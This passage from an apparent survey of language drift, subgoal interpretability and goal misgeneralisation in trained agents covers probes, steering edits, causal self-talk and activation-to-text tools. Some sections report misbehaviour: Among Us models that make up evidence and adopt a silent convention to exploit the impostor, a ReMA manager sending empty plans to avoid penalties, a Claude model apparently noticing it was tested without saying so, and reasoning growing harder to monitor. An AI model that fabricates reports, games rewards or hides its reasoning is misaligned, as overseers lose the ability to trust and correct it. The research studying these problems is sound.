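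Visual grounding ties words to something outside the pair. Jacob and colleagues cite earlier work that used images to reduce drift in a system that translated through an intermediate language. A similar check in MiniRTS might reward the worker for building the unit an instruction names. This works for words like "swordman" that refer to something visible, but would be harder to apply to an instruction such as "wait until it is safe".

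Pairing an agent with many partners makes private conventions harder to keep, because a convention fails with any partner who doesn't share it. But if all the partners learn together on the same task, they can adopt the same convention, however many of them there are.

### Drift in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The networks in the MiniRTS study had fewer than three million parameters each and learned their language from a single game. Today's language models learn far more about how people use words before any training on task reward, but researchers who train them on it have run into similar problems.

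Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to play a version of Among Us, in which crewmates discuss who among them is the impostor and then vote. A penalty discouraged the models from drifting away from their original language. When the researchers set it too low, every model trained with reinforcement learning produced random tokens after a few rounds of training. In other runs, the crewmates learned to say nothing, so that they could vote out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game at first, but only because the impostor didn't know the convention. Freezing one crewmate's weights solved the problem, since that crewmate didn't learn to stay silent with the others.

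The final models discussed suspects in readable English and won twice as often as models trained on the game's reward alone, but they also made up evidence. Their training rewarded messages that made other crewmates more certain of the true impostor, whether or not the messages were accurate. A message can therefore keep its ordinary meaning without accurately reporting what the agent observed.

When language models work as manager and worker, the manager's messages can also stop serving as subgoals. *ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to plan the solution to a mathematics problem and another to carry out the plan. In one experiment, the manager could break the problem into parts, rewrite it or send an empty plan. Managers with one billion parameters soon sent only empty plans, which avoided penalties for bad formatting, while those with eight billion varied their plans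 with the difficulty of the problem. Under some reward settings, the manager wrote solutions and the worker checked them, so labelling the manager's output a "plan" would have misdescribed its function.

*HiPER* (2026) trains a single language model to write a subgoal and then an action, and calculates a separate learning signal for each. This can teach the model which subgoals improve its results, but a subgoal can improve results even if its wording is misleading.

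The most direct recent study concerns the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compare reinforcement learning that rewards only the correct answer with supervised training on written solutions. They define drift as the average distance between what people would write, including the answer, and what the model writes:

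LD(π) = E[ D_KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) ) ]

Here x is the question, z the reasoning, y the answer and P the distribution of human text. D_KL measures how badly the model π predicts that text, and it is infinite if the model assigns zero probability to something a person might write.

Rewarding only the answer provably sets no limit on how far a model can drift from human-like reasoning. The proof mixes the original model with a second one that writes the least human-like reasoning possible and then gives the most likely correct answer. As the second model's share grows, drift increases without limit and the reward never falls. Supervised training does limit drift, because a model that drifted too far would no longer fit the written solutions.

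Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school-level arithmetic problems, running each method five times per model. They measured legibility by having other language models read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guess the answer it was leading to. Reinforcement learning produced less legible reasoning than supervised training in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. Most of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer, whereas the other two had to learn to solve the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. This is plausible, but the contrast depends on one model and one set of problems.

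In an example resembling the swordman case, a question asked for the price of grooming a dog, at $100 with a 30 percent discount. The Llama model wrote that "the total cost of the dog" was $100, using the phrase for the cost of the grooming, then took off the discount and correctly answered $70. The models' answers also depended on their written reasoning. When the researchers replaced it with reasoning written for another question, the probability of the original answer fell in every group of models.

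Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn, and they infer that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The theorem supports this less than it seems to. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and people sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that is certain of the right answer has infinite drift even if it writes its reasoning exactly as people do. They acknowledge that the increase in drift can come entirely from the answers. But they argue that if people can't solve a problem, and a model writes the reasoning people usually write and then answers correctly, that reasoning must have changed its meaning. That may be true of very hard problems, but it doesn't show that a model has to misuse words to solve problems that people can solve and explain.

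In the Llama and Gemma experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning were also worse at reading each other's reasoning than models trained on written solutions. Each run had apparently drifted in its own direction, so a second copy of an agent may not interpret the first reliably. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events, limiting them to terms they apply the same way, and repeating the test to catch later drift. The method reduced disagreement by 51 percent in fine-tuned language models. But two agents that both use "swordman" for spearmen would pass the test and still mislead a viewer, so the test would also have to include a person or a record of how people use the word.

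## Subgoals read from a network's internal activity

When an agent has no manager whose messages researchers could record, any trace of its subgoals lies in the numbers its network computes between observation and action. Nobody chose the meanings of those numbers in advance, so researchers have to guess which concepts the network might use, check whether its activity contains them, and then test whether its actions depend on them.

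### Probes and edits

The usual tool is a linear probe. Let h be the list of numbers that a network has computed at some point in its processing. For each label k, such as KEY or DOOR, the probe has a list of weights w_k and calculates

score(k) = w_k · h

The dot means the same multiply-and-add as in Director's reward, and the label with the highest score is the prediction. To find the weights, a researcher runs the agent many times, records h, labels each record with the right answer and adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the labels. The agent's own network doesn't change. Researchers keep the probe this simple so that it can't compute the answer by itself.

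Suppose the agent in the seven-square room is a single network with no manager. Two of its internal numbers, h₁ and h₂, are both 1 until the agent gets the key and −1 afterward. The later layers use only h₂, and the agent steps left when h₂ is positive. A probe that outputs KEY when 3h₁ + h₂ is positive and DOOR when it is negative will be right at every step. A probe that uses only h₁ will also be right at every step, even though h₁ has no effect on the agent's actions.

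A network's internal activity can easily contain information that the network doesn't use. A layer may pass on part of its input, or a number may be left over from a finished calculation. In Lowe and colleagues' communication game, even an untrained message output carried some information about the sender's next move.

To test whether the network uses the information a probe reads from h, a researcher edits h, usually along the probe's weights, and watches what the agent does. In the example, the smallest change that takes the probe's score from 4 to −4 moves (h₁, h₂) from (1, 1) to (−1.4, 0.2). The probe now outputs DOOR as confidently as it had output KEY, but the agent still steps left because h₂ is still positive. Most of the edit changed h₁, which the later layers don't use. An edit in the same direction would have to take the score below −6 to make the agent step the other way. A failed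 edit can therefore mean that the network doesn't use the information, or just that the probe's weights point partly in the wrong direction.

### A Sokoban agent with no separate planner

Bush and colleagues applied both steps to an agent whose layout makes probing easier. Its network has three layers that carry activity from one move to the next. Before each move, it makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. Every layer keeps 32 numbers, or channels, for each of the board's 64 squares. The agent learned from reward over 250 million steps, and no part of its design is reserved for planning.

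They proposed two concepts that such an agent might plan with. "Agent approach direction" records, for each square, whether the agent will step onto it later in the episode and from which direction it will next do so. "Box push direction" records whether the agent will later push a box off the square and in which direction it will next do so. Each concept has five values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on the agent's later moves, so the researchers could assign them only after the episode. But the probe's input comes from before those moves, so its prediction is not an after-the-fact account of them.

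A probe might succeed only because the answer can be inferred from the board, since a box beside an empty target will probably end up on it. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the board alone and compared them with the probes trained on the agent's activity, using 1,000 new episodes. Because most squares have the value "never", they scored the probes with macro F1, which counts all five values equally and penalises both misses and false alarms. The probes on the agent's activity did far better than the baseline at every layer. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline considerably but barely helped the other probes, so the agent apparently stores its predictions about a square at that square's own position.

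This baseline rules out an easy guess from the board, but it is easy to beat. A linear probe can't solve a Sokoban puzzle, so almost any information the network had computed about likely moves would beat it, even if the network didn't use that information to choose its own moves.

When the decoded values are drawn on the board as arrows, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, although sometimes a necessary arrow is missing. The routes also improve with time. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as those ticks passed. The board hadn't changed, so the improvement must have come from computation. They also examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time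 only once the probes could decode both concepts well. This fits the idea that the agent plans with these concepts, but both changes could also have happened as it became more competent in general.

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, the researchers built two sets of 200 levels, each set made from 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. In the first set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. In the second, three boxes stood next to their targets, and the agent could push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the direction that led into the long route, until the agent had made that move. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved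 the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

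The probe weights clearly had an effect that random weights usually didn't, most convincingly for boxes at layer 3. But the random results varied widely. For the agent's route at layer 3, their standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points across five sets of weights, so at least one random set must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. These levels have only two routes, so perhaps any strong disturbance along the short one can be enough to send the agent down the other.

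Success with the probe weights proves that these numbers can change the agent's route, but not that they determine it when nobody interferes. Suppose the network in the seven-square room has a third number, h₃, which is 0 in every normal episode, and the agent steps left when h₂ + h₃ is above 0. An experimenter can send the agent right every time by setting h₃ to −5, even though h₃ has never influenced a normal step. To show that the agent ordinarily relies on a number, the experimenter needs a different test, such as removing the information the number carries and seeing what the agent can no longer do.

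### Good predictions that barely steer

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested the same type of network on much harder levels. They edited the activity by the smallest change that raises a chosen label's score to a set value α:

h′ = h + w · (α − w · h) / ‖w‖²

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and the edit applies only if the score is below α. They also added probes for two concepts closer to subgoals in the everyday sense, which box the agent will deal with next and which target it will use. The table compares how well each probe predicts (F1, out of 100) with how often an edit along its weights changes the agent's action to match.

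| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average (%) | Edits that worked, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box from each square | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The researchers added the best-case figure because edits seemed to redirect a box only when the new move didn't obviously trap it. For box directions, they tried all three alternatives and counted a success if any worked.

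The probe for the next box offers the kind of explanation a viewer would want, such as "It is going for the left-hand box next", and it predicts better than the probe for the agent's direction. But editing the network's activity to change the predicted box almost never changes what the agent does. The network may plan in terms of arrows on squares, with the next box merely following from them. The edit may also have been poor. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that editing only one square leaves contradictory information at the others, and they found that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped interfering.

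Success rates for the agent's own direction differ widely between the two studies. Bush and colleagues changed its route in up to 98.8 percent of levels, while the later, harder test averaged 7.1 percent. The studies used different networks and slightly different concepts, but the difference between the tests probably matters more, because success also depends on the edit and the situation. Bush and colleagues edited a whole route, step by step, in levels designed to have one alternative. The later test required a particular change of direction in levels where most changes would be mistakes.

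Some of the agent's moves had no destination that a probe could decode. At the start of a level, it often walked in a circle. The plan that the box probe decoded changed 60 percent faster during these circles than at other times. When Taufeeque and colleagues penalized standing still slightly less than moving during training, the agent spent more of its circling time standing still, but the total time stayed the same. They conclude that it was delaying moves it couldn't undo to gain computing time. An arrow towards a box would therefore not be the reason for those steps, even if it correctly predicted a later push.

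### Finding the plan without a probe

In a second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group examined the network's channels one by one. They found that many channels each stand for a single direction. If the channel for "box goes right" is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right. They labelled 59 of the 96 channels as path channels, which hold the future routes of boxes or the agent. Another eight hold the next move, eight mainly mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

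This made it possible to test whether the agent relies on these plans in normal play, which steering does not test. At each step, the researchers set a channel's stored value to zero and let the network recompute it from what remained. The channel could still respond to the current board, but it could no longer carry a plan from one step to the next. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for a random 37 of the path channels. The agent evidently depends on the plans stored in the path channels when it plays normally. The 10.5 percent drop shows that the labelled routes don't fully explain its performance.

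The researchers also repeated the steering test, this time editing the channels directly. They compared the results with the best-case figures for the earlier probes.

| What the edited numbers represent | Edits that changed the move as intended (%) |
|---|---|
| Next move, copied to all squares | 99.7 |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Later moves of boxes, from channels | 86.3 |
| Later moves of boxes, from a probe | 82.5 |
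| Later moves of the agent, from channels | 53.2 |
| Later moves of the agent, from a probe | 20.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a "predictive, not causal" representation, because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probe with weights 3 and 1 in the seven-square room has this fault. The evidence is good for the agent's moves, where the channels did more than twice as well as the probe. For the boxes, the difference is less than four points and the margins of error overlap, so the box probe had found something largely causal.

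The two best results came from the channels that explain least. A channel that holds the next move controls the agent almost perfectly because hardly any processing comes after it, but "it went left because its next move was left" explains nothing to a viewer. A high success rate for edits is therefore a reason to trust an explanation only if the edited quantity also gives some information about where the agent is heading.

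Because the channels have simple meanings, the researchers could work out from the network's weights how it builds a plan. Some weights start short stretches of route at the boxes and the targets. Others extend each stretch one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes for a box compete, the more active direction suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the weights between the channels for "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. They also predicted that strengthening the extending weights would let the network maintain longer plans. Multiplying these weights by 1.4 enabled an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 board.

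An account at this level can explain why the agent chose one route over another, which the arrows don't show. The activity in the path channels doesn't reflect a route's length, even though each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first. By exploiting this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes.

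The two earlier studies decoded much the same arrows but interpreted them differently. Bush and colleagues saw a strong resemblance to a search that evaluates plans. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network didn't compare complete plans by their value, because they could find no number representing that value. The arrows don't show how the network chooses among them. The account based on weights is more informative, but a person had to inspect every channel to produce it. It describes one trained network in detail, though the researchers found the main components in four others.

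### Where a subgoal is legible and where it has an effect

In the networks that Kobayashi and colleagues trained to predict other agents' moves, the depth at which they looked turned out to matter. A probe on the six-layer network for the grid world could identify an agent's current destination better and better up to the fourth layer, and about as well from there to the last. It also became more confident as the agent moved and gave the network more evidence. (These networks learned from recordings, so the probe decodes an estimate of where the recorded agent was going.)

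The researchers then looked for the depth at which an adjustment could best make the network itself head for a chosen location. Each location has its own adjustment, a table of numbers U:

h ← h + Uh

The adjustments worked best near the middle of the network and less well towards either end. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the network needs several layers to turn a destination into a single move. By the last layer, the move is largely settled, so changing the destination there comes too late, even though it can still be read.

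In the Sokoban studies, an edit could always have failed because the probe's weights pointed in the wrong direction. That objection is weaker here, because the researchers didn't reuse the probe's weights. They trained a separate adjustment for each depth, with reaching the destination as the aim. A more complicated adjustment might still have worked in the late layers. The result is a problem for anyone designing a display, because the last layer gives accurate predictions but is a poor place to find what controls the agent.

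Those adjustments required the researchers to label each destination. The metacontroller, the network that learned without such labels, keeps a code z, which determines the current adjustment, and at each step it proposes a new code and computes a number β between 0 and 1:

z = β · (new code) + (1 − β) · (old code)

If β is close to 0, the old adjustment stays in place, and if it is close to 1, a new one replaces it. Training rewarded accurate predictions of the next move and penalised codes that carried a lot of information, but it didn't specify when to switch. Even so, β came to act almost like an on-off switch, and in recordings of a four-legged robot it switched when the robot's true destination changed.

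This depended on keeping the original network frozen while the metacontroller learned. When the researchers trained both together, the pair still met its training objective, but for most strengths of the penalty it switched codes only once, at the start of a sequence. If the original network can change too, it can apparently learn to carry out a whole sequence from a single code. A person watching the codes would then see one symbol throughout, much as when a single option takes over an entire task. The jointly trained pair also had almost no success when the researchers used its codes for reinforcement learning on harder tasks. Freezing one part protects the meaning of the other part's messages here too, as it did for workers that had learned words from people.

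During training, the metacontroller received the whole recorded sequence, including later moves. Its codes therefore depended partly on moves the robot had yet to make, so a match between the codes and the moves isn't evidence that the codes came first. For reinforcement learning, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced this part with a policy that receives only the sequence so far.

### Training an agent to depend on its own report

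In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) trained agents to use their own readable reports, instead of searching a finished network for something that controls it. They start from a decoder, a network that turns the agent's memory m into a message z. They call the message correlationally faithful if the agent's behaviour fits it, and causally faithful if the behaviour would also change to fit a different message an experimenter substituted. An ordinary decoder's message can't be causally faithful, because it doesn't go back into the agent.

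Feeding the message back along with the next observation hardly helps. The agent's memory already contains whatever the message contains, so the agent can ignore the message, just as a worker can ignore a subgoal that it could have predicted from the state. Causal self-talk therefore takes some of the memory away during training. The agent's memory reverts to an earlier state m′ from the same episode, and the agent has to continue from the old memory, the new observation x and the current message:

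m_next = f(x, z, m′)

The message is then the agent's only record of what it had learned in between.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use it. The first rewards the agent for doing well at the task after losing its memory. The second trains the agent to reconstruct the memory it would have had, and the third trains it to act as it would have acted with that memory. The last two can use recordings of past episodes, so the agent never has to act without its memory during training.

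They tested the method in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms. Each outer room contains a duck with a different made-up name, such as "dax". The agent starts in the central room and is told to collect the duck with a certain name. It can check a duck's name only by going into the room and looking at the duck. After each attempt, the names have a 10 percent chance of being shuffled, so the agent has to remember where it saw each name and revise that memory when it turns out to be wrong. In one version, the message gives a supposed room for each of the four names. In another, it is a sentence naming the room of the duck the agent has to collect.

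When the agent is in the central room with its memory reset to the start of the episode, the duck it needs could be in any of four rooms. The message can then supply up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information that the agent can't get elsewhere. If its memory were intact, the same message would add almost no new information.

To measure causal faithfulness, the researchers gave the agent a message naming a random room for the duck and recorded whether the agent went to that room next. When the decoder's message was only fed back into the agent, the agent went to the named room barely more often than chance. When the message was a list of rooms, all three kinds of self-talk raised this rate substantially without making the messages any worse at matching the agent's normal behaviour. Results were weaker when the message was a sentence. Training on reward still had a strong effect, imitating the agent's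 normal actions had a moderate one, and reconstructing memory either interfered with learning the task or failed to make the agent follow its messages.

The researchers could also use the messages to guide the agents. They shuffled the names before every attempt, which made anything the agents remembered useless, and supplied the correct location in a message. Agents trained with causal self-talk could use this information to earn reward.

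Roy and colleagues always reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode, both in training and when they replaced a message. If an agent follows its message after this reset, it can use the message when it has no memory to rely on. In ordinary play it has both, and the two normally agree, so the test can't show which one it uses. Resetting to the start also means that the message has to contain everything relevant to the agent's behaviour. That is feasible with four ducks but, as Roy and colleagues acknowledge, unrealistic in more complex environments. They propose reverting to more recent memories instead, which would train agents to combine a message with what they still remember.

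The success of training on reward may also be partly due to the task. An accurate message helps the agent find the duck, so training for reward also encourages faithfulness, which won't always be true. Some of the accuracy also came from training the decoder on the ducks' true locations, which are easy to get in a simulation. The messages describe what the agent believes about the ducks, not what it is trying to do. Roy and colleagues think the method could be extended to goals and plans with suitable training data, but for most agents nobody has a list of true subgoals to train on.

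### Translating activity into text

Probes and decoders with fixed labels can detect only what a researcher thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, present a method for describing a language model's internal activity in free-form text. One network, the verbaliser, receives a list of numbers from inside the model and writes a short text. A second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to reproduce the numbers. Both start as copies of the model under study, and reinforcement learning trains them together to make the reconstruction as close as possible.

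As with a manager and a worker, the shared reward doesn't ensure that words keep their usual meanings, since the reconstruction would be just as good if both networks swapped "key" and "door". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful.

Separate tests provide evidence that the descriptions are nonetheless informative. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training progressed, and they revealed traits of a user, such as an occupation, that the model could have inferred from the conversation. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they pointed to cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these cases with other methods. In a benchmark that involved investigating a deliberately misaligned model,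 AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it.

An accurate description, like an ordinary probe, can show only that the model's activity contains some information. An experimenter could test further by changing one phrase in the description, using the reconstructor to convert the edited text back into numbers, putting them into the model and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

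Another approach, the Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how activity there affects later processing. It uses Jacobians, which are tables of how much a small change in one set of numbers changes another, and averages them over many positions in many texts. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved lens groups similar activity and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. It more reliably revealed the intermediate results a model used in its reasoning, though they call this finding preliminary.

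Demand for such tools is growing because the models' own written reasoning is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Methods that turn activity into text are among the more promising results. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them for models in use, but the team doesn't yet consider the methods dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

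## When several descriptions fit the same subgoal

A subgoal can have the wrong label even when it controls every move a worker makes. In the seven-square room, an obedient worker that receives KEY walks left to a yellow key. "Get the key", "go left" and "reach the yellow thing" describe that walk equally well. Recordings from the original room can't show which label is right, because the key there is always yellow and on the left. The label can be wrong from the start, even if the subgoal's meaning never changes during training.

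An experimenter has to change the room so that the labels predict different moves in order to choose among them. Suppose the worker sees the room through a camera, starts on the middle square and always receives KEY. The table shows the first step each label predicts.

| Room | "Get the key" | "Go left" | "Reach the yellow thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow key on the left (original) | left | left | left |
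| Yellow key on the right | right | left | right |
| Blue key on the left, yellow cup on the right | left | left | right |
| Blue key on the right, yellow cup on the left | right | left | left |

Because a step can go only two ways, no single room separates all three labels, but any two of the altered rooms do. For example, a worker that steps right toward the yellow key in one room and left toward the blue key in another fits only "get the key".

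With n tests of this kind, an experimenter can separate at most 2ⁿ labels, and there is no limit to the number of possible labels. The label "Get the key in rooms of up to 20 squares, and go left in larger ones" passes every test in the table. A test in a room of 21 squares could rule it out, but it couldn't rule out the same label with the limit set at 100. A network could learn something similar, even though such labels look contrived. In a large enough room, the key may be too small to show up in the camera image, and the worker may fall back on going left.

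### Agents that learned a different goal

The best-known experiments on this problem concern an agent's overall goal, but subgoals raise the same difficulty. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its reward was for.

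"Move right" and "move to the end wall" both fit this behaviour. To separate them, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran on through it every time, which rules out the wall as the target of its actions. (With no exceptions in 114 trials, the true exception rate is probably below about 2.6 percent.) But the critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so someone who labelled the goal from the critic's output would have chosen "the wall".

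"Move right" isn't quite accurate either. The agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin had some effect on the agent's behavior.

Another of their games resembles the key-and-door room. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. Someone who had watched it in training would probably have said that it was getting a key in order to open a chest. They would have been right that it was getting a key, but the agent had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake.

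More varied training can prevent some of these errors. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. But in a maze where the target was always near one corner, Langosco and colleagues had to make the area where the target could appear quite large before the agent stopped relying on location.

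*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) offers a reason why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. If the key moves in one episode out of a thousand, a worker that always goes left loses at most a thousandth of its average reward, so training on the average hardly corrects it. The alternative is to minimise the worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the most it could have got. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. *CoinRun* (2023) instead has an agent keep learning on the altered levels without receiving any reward there.

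### When "yellow" was the wrong word

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so "reach the yellow thing" seemed a good label.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found reasons to doubt it. The game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. Most of the first 100 still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the yellow gem.

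The explanation lies partly in how the network receives colour. An image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green grid alone would respond to a green line in the same way. These agents may therefore never have computed what people call "yellow". The green grid doesn't explain everything, because on black backgrounds an agent's choice between green and red lines accounted for 56 percent of the variation in how often it chose the gem over the red line.

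These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and training levels. A label that experimenters have tested on one agent may therefore be wrong for another with the same training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If one agent in 500 behaves in an unusual way, a researcher who tests 100 agents has an 82 percent chance of missing that behavior.

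More recent work suggests that a single noun may be the wrong form for some labels. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

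In agents trained without distracting objects, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.7 percent of held-out pairs. The preferences were consistent, but they depended on several features. For example, if a worker's score for an object is 2 for being key-shaped plus 1 for being yellow, the worker will choose a blue key over a yellow cup 73 percent of the time. "Get the key" and "reach the yellow thing" are both partly right, but "prefers keys, especially yellow ones" is more accurate than either.

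Shape usually mattered more than colour to these agents, and those that moved on to a second target kept valuing features of the first. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history, using a model with ten adjustable parameters per agent. The history can therefore help researchers choose which rival labels to test. The study is limited by its use of one type of network and one seed per agent, given how much the seed mattered in the earlier mazes.

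### Wrong target or poor skill

If the worker in the seven-square room goes left when the key is on the right, there are two ways to describe the mistake. KEY may mean "go left", which the worker did well, or "get the key", which it did badly. For agents that generate their own targets, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly distinguishes choosing an invalid target from being unable to reach a valid one.

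Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They write a policy as π = p(R), where R is the reward function the agent cares about and p is its planner, the procedure that turns R into actions. For any policy and any R, some planner connects them. A worker that always heads for the key could be doing any of the following:

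- It values the key and picks the best action for getting it.
- It values avoiding the key and always picks the worst action for doing so.
- It values each move it makes for its own sake.
- It values nothing and follows a fixed rule.

These descriptions predict the same moves in every possible room, so altering the room won't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help either, because the last two are about as short as a description of the policy itself, and the second differs from the first only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language, so this part of their argument holds only for "reasonable" languages. They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about how the agent plans. Although they write about human preferences, their proof applies to any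 policy.

An observer who can look inside the agent has more evidence about which description fits. If the program runs the worker until a detector registers that the agent is holding the key, then getting the key is evidently the worker's job, even if it does it badly. Suppose the worker always switches on a lamp on the way to the key. If another part of the agent counts steps to keep them low, switching on the lamp is probably a mistake. If another part earns reward when the room is lit, "light the lamp and get the key" may be the better label. Examining the worker alone would not show which is the case. This reasoning assumes that the names in the program are accurate and that each part exists to serve the part that calls it. A trained network has no names for its internal parts, and nobody designed those parts for a purpose.

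### The argument that no label is correct

Philosophers have used similar cases to argue that there may be no fact about what a mental state or a word means. Applied to subgoals, the argument runs as follows:

1. A label implies how the worker will act on the subgoal in situations that nobody has observed.
2. Any set of observations and tests is finite.
3. For any finite set, there are incompatible labels that fit all the results and differ elsewhere.
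4. No other fact about the agent picks out one of these labels.
5. Therefore, there is no fact about which label is correct.

The first two premises are hard to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* retells the philosopher Saul Kripke's famous illustration of the third. Someone who has never dealt with numbers above 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition for small numbers and 5 for all others. Every sum the person had done before fits both meanings. The label with a limit of 20 squares works the same way.

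The fourth premise is the weakest. A worker's weights already determine how it would act in rooms nobody has tried, so there is a fact about whether it would go left in a room of 100 squares. Experimenters can also copy the worker and run it in as many rooms as they like. When labels predict different moves, then, the problem is usually a lack of knowledge.

But knowing every move the worker would make still doesn't show which moves are mistakes. If the worker goes to keys and sometimes to yellow cups, KEY could mean "key", in which case going to the cups is a mistake, or "key or yellow cup", in which case it isn't. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor tried to solve it with a theory of asymmetric dependence. Roughly, going to a cup is a mistake if the worker responds to cups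 only because it responds to keys, and would respond to keys even if it didn't respond to cups. An experimenter could run a similar test by training the worker to ignore yellow cups. If it then ignores yellow keys as well, "key" was probably the wrong label.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that most theories of mental content rely on two kinds of evidence, information (what in the world a state correlates with) and use (what the state makes the system do). For KEY, an experimenter should check both when the manager emits it and where the worker then goes. Use matters because activity that represents a key might be part of a goal to get it, a goal to avoid it, or just a record that it is there. Chalmers notes that theories based on use alone often leave content indeterminate in many ways, so philosophers increasingly combine the two.

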